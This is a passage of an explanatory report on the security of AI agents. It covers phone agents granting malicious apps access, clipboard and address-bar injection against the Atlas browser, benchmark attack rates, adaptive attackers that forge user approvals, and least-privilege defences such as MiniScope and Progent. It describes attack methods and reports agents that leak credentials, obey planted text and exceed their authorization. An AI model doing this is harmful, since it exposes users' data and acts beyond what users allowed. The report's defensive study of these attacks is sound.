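The task in progress also affected whether agents granted access. In one comparison, a pop-up from the calendar app asked for access to contacts so that the user could share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. Agents allowed it in 43 of 56 trials while working on a calendar task, but in only 6 of 41 while playing music. They may have judged whether the calendar app was relevant to the task and paid little attention to the stated reason. A malicious app would benefit from this, because it would be asking for contacts while the agent was using it on the user's instructions.

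Written reminders worked much better in this study than the developer's instruction did against a malicious app, where 94.12% of permission attempts still succeeded despite the instruction. At least two differences could explain the gap. The pop-ups were optional, whereas the malicious app would not continue without the permission. The reminders also contained a specific question, while the developer's instruction gave general principles. The two experiments don't show how much each difference contributed.

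### Attackers with less control

An outsider who only writes a post or a product description has less power over an agent than the developer of an app. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven phone agents by placing such misleading content in parts of ordinary apps that third parties can normally edit. When the content was written by people, the agents took the wrong action in 28.8% of cases on average. This could mean opening a fake post, leaving the app or stopping the task early, so the figure does not measure how often data leaked.

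The gap between 28.8% and 94.44% doesn't directly measure how much more dangerous a malicious app is, because the studies used different agents, models and criteria. The earlier study's models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also now old. But a malicious app can withhold a refund, which the writer of a product description can't do, and removing that power alone cut success to about half in the later study.

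An older test, *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured whether agents notice that something is private. It showed seven models 7,138 situations taken from real app screens, such as a request to enter a password, and scored whether each model warned the user appropriately. Even with hints, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above 60%, at 67%. These models are several generations old, and the test covered only warnings, not what the agent would then do with the data.

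### Proposed remedies

Wu and colleagues propose three changes to how phones handle agents but have not yet tested any of them. The first is a trusted layer outside the agent that records what the user's task allows: which data the agent may read, for what purpose, and which apps may receive it. An app could not widen those limits. If it insisted on more, the agent would have to stop, and the phone would ask the user directly through a screen the agent could not operate.

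This works well in the refund example, because a request to check a refund doesn't authorize the agent to read the user's contacts. It will be harder to handle legitimate apps that need something the user didn't mention. If users have to approve the sharing of every order number and delivery address, they may start approving requests without reading them.

The second change would have the phone hide private details that the task doesn't need from the agent, while leaving buttons and menus visible. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter against a different threat, the company that runs the model and receives the screenshots. From screenshots of routine tasks, models could extract private details directly with up to 82.5% success and infer facts about the user, such as habits or finances, with about 70% success. Masking sensitive items irrelevant to the task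 cut the success of this profiling by up to 58% and lowered task performance by about 8%. *CAPED* (2026) also describes a defence that hides selected parts of the screen while the agent keeps working.

Such a filter would hide a friend's phone number from the agent if it judged relevance only by the user's request, since the number has nothing to do with a refund. If the filter also considered the malicious shopping app's page, the number would seem necessary for the task. Filtering would also do little to stop the agent from granting permissions, since the agent can press "Allow" without seeing any contacts.

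The third change is to check data before it moves between apps. A trusted component would compare the data's source, recipient and contents with what the user authorized, even when the agent shares an item without reading it. Wu and colleagues want this component to follow the whole sequence of actions, because each step may look harmless alone. They concede that tracking data as it changes form remains a challenge. For example, when an agent reads a phone number from a screenshot and types it into another app, that app receives ordinary keystrokes, with nothing to show that the number came from Contacts.

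## What part does the clipboard play?

An agent can move text from one app to another by retyping it, using a share button or, as most people would, copying and pasting it. Pasting relies on the clipboard, where a phone or computer keeps whatever someone last copied. The clipboard exists to carry data between apps, and Apple's *NSPasteboard*, a reference page for Mac developers, describes it as "shared by all running apps".

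Pasted text generally comes with no information about whose it was or why someone copied it. The operating system may be able to identify the app it came from, but that doesn't help much, because text copied from a browser could be a news story or a private email. The paste command doesn't identify the text either. It inserts whatever is on the clipboard at that moment, whereas Hardy's customer had to name a file.

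The clipboard creates two risks. An agent may copy private data from one app and paste it where it shouldn't go. Or a web page may put its own text on the clipboard, which the user or the agent later pastes somewhere else. This planted text contains nothing private, but it can lead someone to a page that asks for their password.

### What copying leaves behind

When an agent retypes a phone number, only the receiving app gets it, but a copied number normally stays on the clipboard after the paste, where other apps may be able to read it. According to Apple's *UIPasteboard*, the clipboard's contents also transfer automatically to nearby devices that use the same iCloud account. An app's developer can keep copied items on one device or set them to expire, but the agent's user can't control this. Clipboard managers, which save a history of what someone has copied, may keep the number much longer.

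People run the same risks when they copy things themselves, but they usually know what they copied. The user of an agent may not.

Copying, like sharing, lets an agent move text that its model hasn't read. The agent can select a whole note and copy it, including any text below the visible part of the screen. A log of its actions would show that it pasted something, but not which text it pasted.

### How phones limit clipboard reading

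On older Android phones, an app running in the background could read what a person had copied in another app. On Android 10 or later, only the default keyboard and the app in focus can read the clipboard, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers. According to its *Secure Clipboard Handling* page, Android 12 and later show a brief message when an app pastes from the clipboard, and Android 13 and later clear the clipboard automatically after a time. An app can also flag copied text as sensitive, but this only hides the text in the keyboard's preview.

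Some apps can get around the background limit. OctoClip's *Android Overview*, the documentation for a clipboard manager, lists accessibility access as one way to do this. Many phone assistants already have that access.

Since iOS 14, iPhones have notified the user when an app reads text copied from another app without what Apple calls "user intent". The phone infers intent from actions such as tapping a system paste button or pressing Command-V. Apple's *UIPasteControl* describes a stricter rule from iOS 16 onwards, under which an app's code needs the user's approval to read the clipboard unless the user taps the system's paste button. MacRumors' *iOS 16.1 Introduces New Copy-and-Paste Permission Settings on Per-App Basis* (2022) reported that people could also save a choice for each app. An app can still check for certain types of content, such as a number or a web address, without triggering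 a notice.

### The missing alert on Macs

Macs were much more open. In May 2025, 9to5Mac reported that Mac apps could read the clipboard without the user's knowledge or permission. Apple had already told developers, in an April 2025 entry in its *AppKit updates*, to prepare for an alert that would appear when an app read the clipboard and the user hadn't used a paste control.

Apple seems never to have released the alert beyond a developer preview. *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* (2025), a blog post with later updates, collects developers' reports. Felix Schwarz found in September 2025 that macOS 26 showed the alert only if someone turned it on manually, and Gui Rambo still described it as a developer preview in March 2026. A reader later commented that a test version of macOS 27.2 had disabled even the preview.

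Developers had objected that the alert had no "always allow" button. Apple replied that this was deliberate, because people who see too many alerts might grant permanent access just to stop them. Miguel Arroz, a former Apple employee who had once suggested a similar feature, said the more basic problem was that the system has no simple way to tell whether a paste is legitimate.

### When an agent does the pasting

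Most of these rules are meant to check that a person wants a particular app to have the text. They rely on indirect signs, such as which app is open or what the person tapped, and an agent can produce the same signs.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | When an agent operates the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the keyboard or the app in focus can read (Android) | A person chose to open that app | The agent opened it |
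| Message when an app pastes (Android) | A person is looking at the screen | The user may be doing something else |
| Automatic clearing (Android) | The danger is text left over from earlier | The agent can paste within seconds |
| Approval prompt (iPhone) | A person decides whether to allow the paste | The agent may be able to tap "Allow" |
| No prompt after a tap on the paste button (iPhone) | A person tapped it | The agent may have tapped it |

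The iPhone entries are less certain than the others, because iOS might not treat an agent's simulated tap as a person's, in which case it would show the approval prompt. The prompt may not be much of an obstacle, since agents in the tests by Wu and colleagues readily approved access to contacts on iPhones.

The safeguards still offer some protection against other apps. If an agent copies a bank balance on a recent Android phone, an ordinary app in the background can't read it from the clipboard. But an agent may not need the clipboard. Gu and colleagues warn that an agent working from the command line on a real phone can read private storage directly, without the permission prompts that ordinary apps face.

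### The Atlas clipboard demonstration

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025. The next day, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a video in which the browser's agent visited a website that Pliny had altered. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) explains that when the agent clicked any button on the site, the button replaced whatever was on the user's clipboard with a phishing link, which leads to a fake site that steals passwords.

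According to Pliny, the agent could read the text on the page but not the code behind the button, so it did not detect the change to the clipboard. Training a model to resist prompt injection wouldn't help much here, because the attack required only a click from the agent, with no instructions to the model.

For the attack to work, the user still had to paste the link, for example into the address bar of a new tab, before copying anything else, and then open it without noticing that it was the wrong one. To lose a password, they would also have had to enter it on the fake site. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, says that such a site could also steal the codes people use as a second login step.

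In Pliny's demonstration, the page changed the clipboard but did not read its old contents, and no private data moved between apps. Android Authority describes clipboard injection more broadly, as a way to intercept what people copy as well as change it. A page can play the same trick on a person who clicks its button, but an agent makes the trick harder to notice because the user may not know that anyone clicked anything. The agent was a confused deputy in the limited sense that it used its ability to click on the user's behalf to let a stranger's page change the user's clipboard.

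### Links pasted into the address bar

The security company NeuralTrust found a related problem in Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to the agent. TechSpot reports that a deliberately malformed link could look like a web address but contain plain-language instructions. If someone pasted the link into the bar, Atlas treated the instructions as the user's own and trusted them more than it would trust text on a web page.

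In this case the user had to copy the link and paste it into the bar. The agent could then have, for example, opened a fake Google page or deleted files from the user's Google Drive. The user would have been present, but would probably have thought they were opening a website. NeuralTrust recommended reading addresses more strictly and asking users whether they meant to visit a site or instruct the agent. Both are ordinary software fixes that don't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

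### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's first response dealt with prompt injection in general. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that the company had tested Atlas extensively and trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, but that the problem remained "unsolved". He pointed to a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and to Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. When Nolan asked for comment, OpenAI referred to Stuckey's post.

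Neither mode seems well suited to stopping Pliny's attack. The clipboard is part of the computer, so logging out of websites doesn't protect it, and an attacker can put the button on a page that doesn't look sensitive.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) announced a retrained agent and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI had trained a model to invent attacks, try them on a simulated copy of the agent and improve them using the agent's reasoning. In one attack the model found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation instead. OpenAI also advised people to log in to as few sites as possible, give specific instructions and check what they were confirming.

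That work could make the agent better at rejecting hostile text it reads, but Pliny's agent never saw the text on the clipboard. The December announcement doesn't mention the clipboard or the address bar, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed how Atlas handles either.

Researchers could still steer Atlas in other ways the following year. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX, which also found ClaudeBleed, had bypassed the guardrails of Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers.

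### Checking where pasted text came from

Apple has since added a protection against planted text, aimed at criminals who persuade people to paste harmful commands into Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains that macOS 26.4 and later can warn someone who pastes text there from a browser, mail program or messaging app. The warning depends on which app the text came from, not on what the text contains.

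In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) analyzed the feature and found that the system's internal record of a paste identifies both the source app and the receiving app. Other companies' security tools could not subscribe to these records. So a Mac can identify where pasted text came from, even though the clipboard doesn't label the text with its source for the receiving app. A later section discusses labels that follow data from app to app.

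The warning would probably miss many people who use agents, because it appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days and has no common developer tools installed. A separate check covers more people. It monitors what happens after someone pastes into any command-line app and blocks known malicious behaviour. Neither is meant to stop an agent from pasting private text into a web form.

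### How little anyone has measured

No published study appears to measure separately how often agents leak data through the clipboard. Pliny's video shows that a page could plant text on the clipboard when an agent clicks, but it doesn't give a success rate or show whether anyone lost a password.

The closest studies don't measure the clipboard's role. Cen and colleagues looked at what screenshots reveal about a phone's owner. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 146 tasks in which an agent can leak a password or other credential even while keeping it out of its visible reply. The leak routes it lists include tool calls, logs, the agent's memory and outgoing messages, but not the clipboard.

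*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer disclose information where it doesn't belong. In a set of 50 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked information in 8 of the 10 runs where it got far enough to produce something, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 14. The samples are small, and the results don't show how many of the leaks, if any, involved copying and pasting.

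To treat clipboard mistakes as a separate class of failure, a test suite would have to record what agents copy as well as what they finally write. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 330 attacks on personal agents and sorted them by nine kinds of harm and twelve strategies. Their checks inspect files and app records after each run, where a password the agent pasted into a form would look the same as one it typed.

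The lack of a figure probably matters less for direct leaks than for the clipboard's side effects. Wu and colleagues found that most agents would retype a contact's number for a malicious app, and an agent that would retype it would presumably paste it too. There is much less evidence on how often agents leave private text where another app can read it, or paste text that somebody else planted.

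## How often do agents give way, and do better models solve the problem?

Published attack success rates for AI agents range from under 1% to nearly 100%. Some of that range comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from which attacks the researchers tried and what they counted as a success.

### What counts as a success

Suppose an injected email tells an agent to send a contract to a stranger. One researcher might count the attack as successful as soon as the model proposes the call, and another only if the contract arrives. A third might put a unique marker in the contract and count any run where it appears in the wrong place, including the agent's own log. Which definition a study uses can determine its result. In the Silent Egress experiment, a list of allowed web domains cut completed leaks to zero, but attempted leaks stayed at 30 out of 30.

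The measured rate of compromise also depends on the scoring method. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, scored the same runs in two ways. On average, 19.6% of runs counted as compromised with a language model as judge, and 15.4% with a simpler heuristic.

Agents also overshare when nobody attacks them, as the phone studies found. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) therefore leaves out any violation that also occurred without an injection, to avoid attributing the agent's ordinary mistakes to the attacker.

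An attack can fail without the agent recognizing it. In *INFUSE*, no model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, far too few to account for all the failed attacks. GPT-5 often mistook the injected instructions for part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

### Benchmarks since 2024

The best-known early tests were InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. AgentDojo combines 97 ordinary user tasks with injected text to make 629 security tests. According to *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), an attack in either test typically succeeds when openly hostile text triggers a forbidden tool call. A model that has learned to spot such text can score well on these tests and still fall for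 subtler attacks.

Later tests made the attacks more realistic. LLMail-Inject collected injections that people wrote for a public contest. ConVerse hid malicious requests in plausible conversations between agents and reported privacy violations in up to 88% of cases. *On Task, Off Track* used injections that stay close to what the user asked for.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo ran models inside programs written for the experiments, so a failure might be caused by the program and might not occur in a real product. SafeClawArena, the benchmark in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, instead runs real agent platforms and simulates only the outside services.

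### Cheaper models and flagships

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models. The injected text contained a request for an unauthorized action, presented as necessary for the user's task, much like the refund page in the phone study. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, and fifteen flagship models 18.9%. These were attempts in a sandbox, so the rates don't show how often an attacker would have obtained anything.

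Rates varied widely among individual models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but both groups included models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups and leaves the full results to a companion manuscript. The flagships probably differ from the cheaper models in safety training as well as general ability, and the sweep can't separate their effects.

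A second set of tests compared this wording with a cruder request for the same action. The scenarios came from one author, and each lasted a single turn.

| Model | Attempts, crude request | Attempts, request presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

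Gemma would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the crude request. Latam-GPT appeared to give way less often in Spanish, perhaps because it resisted better in that language or because it had trouble formatting its tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic leaves both explanations open.

### Leaks from personal agents

SafeClawArena tests "Claw-like" agents, named after OpenClaw, which run continuously on a person's computer with lasting access to their files, passwords and online services. Of its 406 tasks, 146 are the credential-leak tasks from the previous section. Each task starts in a fresh container with fake credentials that contain unique markers. The agent can use simulated Google mail, documents and other services. Afterwards, a program searches nine kinds of output for the markers.

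The researchers ran five models on OpenClaw and on SeClaw, a variant with extra defences. They also calculated how much leaked, giving more weight to a database password than to a chat token. The table shows both measures for the 146 tasks. The second has been converted from a security score to a share leaked.

| Model | OpenClaw, attack success | OpenClaw, weighted share leaked | SeClaw, attack success | SeClaw, weighted share leaked |
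|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 68% | 30.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57% | 14.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 65% | 50.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 42% | 41.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 33% | 17.1% | 6% |

A third platform, NemoClaw, had attack success rates within about four points of OpenClaw's.

With Claude Opus 4.6, SeClaw did worse on one measure and better on the other. The attack success rate doubled from 8.2%, but the weighted share of credentials that leaked fell from 33% to 6%. A third of the credentials could leak at an 8.2% success rate only if many runs leaked something without counting as successful attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. For both models, which platform looks safer depends on the measure used.

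"Attack" is also a loose term for many of these tasks. In six of the ten categories, which contain 80 of the 146 tasks, nobody plants any text. In one task, the user asks the agent to read two configuration files and log every service parameter in a Google Sheet. If the agent copies the passwords too, it has been careless, but no outsider has manipulated it.

A separate group of 100 tasks does use text planted in documents that the user asks the agent to read. On OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 followed the planted text in 17% of tasks, and the other four models followed it in 58% to 67%. In most of these tasks, following the text changes a decision or action rather than causing a leak. For example, the agent might report that a rejected paper had been accepted.

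### Are more capable models safer?

Newer and larger models generally do better in these tests, but greater ability can also help an attacker. Lan and colleagues had argued that better instruction-following could make a model more vulnerable, and one group of SafeClawArena tasks supports this. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to run an add-on's script, which secretly collects credentials. Judging by the scores on NemoClaw, Opus 4.6 ran the harmful code in 16 of 20 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 8, although Opus was much safer overall. The SafeClawArena researchers attribute this to Opus's greater willingness to do what the user had asked.

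Rankings also change from one test to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no unauthorized attempts in the 27-model sweep, yet it followed the planted text in 58 of SafeClawArena's 100 document tasks on OpenClaw. Wu and colleagues tested mostly smaller models on the phone attack in which an app withholds a refund, so it is still unclear whether better models would resist it.

### What the companies report

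Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the models' abilities and safety tests. It reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. In its guide to the card, the firm Digital Applied (2026) highlights a success rate of 0.41% for injections against coding agents, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. That test allowed 200 attempts per scenario by an adaptive attacker, who changes the text in response to the model's defences. Because the test covered coding, the figure may not apply to an agent that reads someone's mail.

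*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, reports that resistance to injection had improved again. It also reports that Mythos 5.1's general behaviour was relatively weak in one respect, as the model accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify. Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the June and September results no longer describe its latest models.

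OpenAI has been less specific about its Atlas browser. Its December 2025 account of how it retrained the browser's agent gives no attack success rate from before or after the retraining. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

### Why a low rate may not be low enough

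An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent gives way to 1% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but sending 1,000 emails raises it back to about 63%.

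It matters whether a published success rate counts single attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of single attempts succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, then by the same formula, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If the attacker instead broke 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model is far safer.

Real attempts are often not independent. A model tends to respond similarly to the same text, so sending it again may achieve little. An average attack success rate of 1% could also mean that one setup in a hundred always gives way and the rest never do. Repeated attempts against a single user would then hardly raise the risk above 1%, but an attacker could still reach the vulnerable users by writing to many people.

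Attackers who learn from failure succeed much more often than independent attempts would. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for something like a summary. Ordinary emails got the assistant to send a message in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). The researchers then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the emails. It knew the assistant's standing instructions and could revise each email after a failure, up to 45 emails per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. If it had made 45 independent attempts, each with a 0.67% chance of success, at least one would have worked in about 26% of scenarios.

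Persistence explains only part of the gap, because the attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user giving permission. The most effective emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

These figures count any use of the email tool, however harmless the message, so the 96.7% is not a rate of data theft. A request to acknowledge receipt of a document is much easier to justify than a request to forward a private contract.

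### Can training be enough?

OpenAI argues for training on the grounds that a company can find attacks before criminals do. It has more computing power than most attackers, and it can see its agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. The attacking model described in the previous section can steer the agent through harmful tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It expects this cycle to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

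However, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The BusinessGhana article also cites Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, who considers this kind of training only part of the solution.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that training models to resist injections addresses a shrinking share of the problem. They argue that an action should be judged by whether it is appropriate in its context, which a polite, ordinary email can misrepresent without looking like an attack. They tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist injections, and found that the training made one such failure more common. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original model.

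That result comes from one training method on one open model. It doesn't show that OpenAI's approach would fail in the same way, since OpenAI could train its agent on forged permissions too.

The paper's broader, mathematical argument starts with two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the user approved a reply, and in the other, an attacker forged the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so training can lower one only by raising the other.

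The proof is sound, but it applies only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs of situations will always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can check. In their experiment, the assistant could send email but had no tool for searching the user's sent messages, where it could have seen that a forged approval was missing. A real assistant could look there or ask the user. The researchers reply that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each check covers only some of them. The limit comes from missing information rather than anything peculiar to language models, since a human secretary with the same email and no way to check it would face the same dilemma.

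How much the limit matters depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a fraction q of the indistinguishable requests are attacks, each successful attack costs H, and each wrongful refusal costs C. The average cost of acting with probability p is

qpH + (1 − q)(1 − p)C.

This is linear in p, so the policy that minimizes it is to always refuse if qH is greater than (1 − q)C and always act if it is smaller. When the request is to send a private contract to an unknown address, H is so large that the agent should stop and ask even if attacks are rare. The limit causes the user little trouble there, but it causes more with routine requests, where constant refusals would make the agent useless and each mistake does only modest harm.

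Some of the paper's other results are encouraging. In one test, a colleague's email included a task the user had authorized and a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not authorized. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, the newer GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The test involved no deliberate deception, but it suggests that clear limits from the user can help at least as much as a newer model.

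Training a model to ignore outside instructions wouldn't stop attacks that contain no instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) misled agents with false data that the agents treated as trustworthy. They could make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click wherever the attacker chose. They explain that current agents don't separate trusted data from untrusted data.

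## How can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A developer can work out that set in advance for a conventional program, but an agent's job changes with each request, so a person or another program has to work it out each time.

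### Narrowing access at five levels

Developers can apply the principle to an agent at five levels. The table shows what each level might mean for the earlier example of an agent asked to summarise the invoices in a user's inbox.

| Level | Full mail grant | Narrowed grant |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | Search, read, send, delete, change settings | Search and read |
| Whether this step needs a tool | Every tool is available throughout | Search first, then read, then no tools while writing the summary |
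| Which values it may use | Any message, any recipient | This month's messages with an invoice attached |
| How much data comes back | Whole messages and attachments | Sender, amount and due date |
| What a sub-agent receives | The same access to the mailbox | The extracted amounts, with no access to mail |

When an agent summarizes emailed invoices, one of them might contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. An agent with full access to the email account can obey it. An agent limited to reading invoices can't, because it has no tool for sending mail and never receives the rest of the inbox. The stranger could still send a bill for work that nobody did, and it would appear in the summary.

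*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, a 2026 paper on tool exposure, combines the first two levels. Its system shows an agent only the tools that would advance the task from its current state. It also hides a risky tool until there is trusted evidence that someone authorized its use. A claim in an email that the user approved a payment shouldn't count as trusted evidence.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) removes private details from the values in a tool call when the tool doesn't need them. The researchers tested it on 90 scenarios, using fixed rules to imitate the habits of four models, so the results don't show how much real models overshare.

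*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) deals with permissions for sub-agents. Its system, CapScope, sets a ceiling on permissions for a whole coding task before the agent reads any files or tool output, so hostile text in them can't raise the ceiling. Sub-agents get only permissions within that ceiling. In the invoice example, a read-only ceiling would have prevented the first agent from passing on permission to make payments.

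OAuth can enforce only some of the limits needed to restrict an agent to its task. A read-only mail scope rules out sending and deleting, but other software has to limit which messages the agent reads. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission to pay a particular amount to a particular person. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that each call would then need its own approval.

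Permissions can also outlast the task, as in the earlier example of a mailbox connected for one trip. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping an agent's privileges minimal over time.

### MiniScope: solving for the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from the scopes that services already publish. Each scope permits a set of methods, operations that a service offers to other programs. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events permits more methods than the one whose name suggests reading all events.

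The agent first submits a plan listing the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then chooses scopes by minimizing

Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v permits. The selected scopes must cover every method in the plan. Picking the narrowest scope for each method separately wouldn't always give the best result, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods belong to more than one branch of the hierarchy.

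The user must approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan requires full access to Gmail, so the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse it. If the user refuses, the task stops and the legitimate reply isn't sent either.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Notion. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took. When they had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. The tests did not include attacks or measure how many tasks failed.

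They did estimate the burden on users by simulating three months of Gmail use, in which 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the type of user. People may not read so many prompts carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a company whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts, although many of those requests were probably legitimate.

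MiniScope also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its advertised tools could only read mail, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete messages. These findings date from December 2025, and connectors change often.

MiniScope cannot make a scope narrower than the service offers. Once a user has approved sending mail, it doesn't stop the agent from writing to the wrong person.

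### Progent: rules on the values in each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets narrower limits with rules about which values a tool call may contain. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then checks each call against the rules and blocks any call they don't permit.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so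 Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent still posts the summary.

A solver checks every proposed change to the rules and can prove whether the new rules permit anything the old ones didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any that add permissions need approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of attacks without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Both tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, to run the agent and write Progent's rules.

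These tests approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step blocked nothing. The low rates depended on the rule-writing model resisting the injected text. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. That reviewer has to use some judgement, because Alice's legitimate tasks and the outsider's instruction both arrive by email.

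The researchers also excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which false information led the agent to choose a different hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't detect them. Rules on tool calls would offer little protection against such attacks, since choosing a hotel is already part of the task.

### AgenTRIM: filtering the tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) restricts which tools an agent can use at each step. The restrictions aim to avoid both excessive agency, where an agent keeps permissions it doesn't need, and insufficient agency, where it fails to use a tool that the task requires. The narrowed invoice grant could cause insufficient agency, because the agent would leave an invoice out of the summary if the supplier sent a link instead of an attachment.

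Shi and colleagues tested a simpler filter, in which a model chooses the tools once, before the agent starts. More attacks succeeded than with Progent, and more ordinary tasks failed. The filter could only remove a tool or allow it with any inputs, so an agent that needed to send one email could write to anyone. Filtering again at each step would shorten the time the email tool was available, but the agent could still send the email to the wrong address unless something checked the recipient.

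### PAuth: deriving limits from the request

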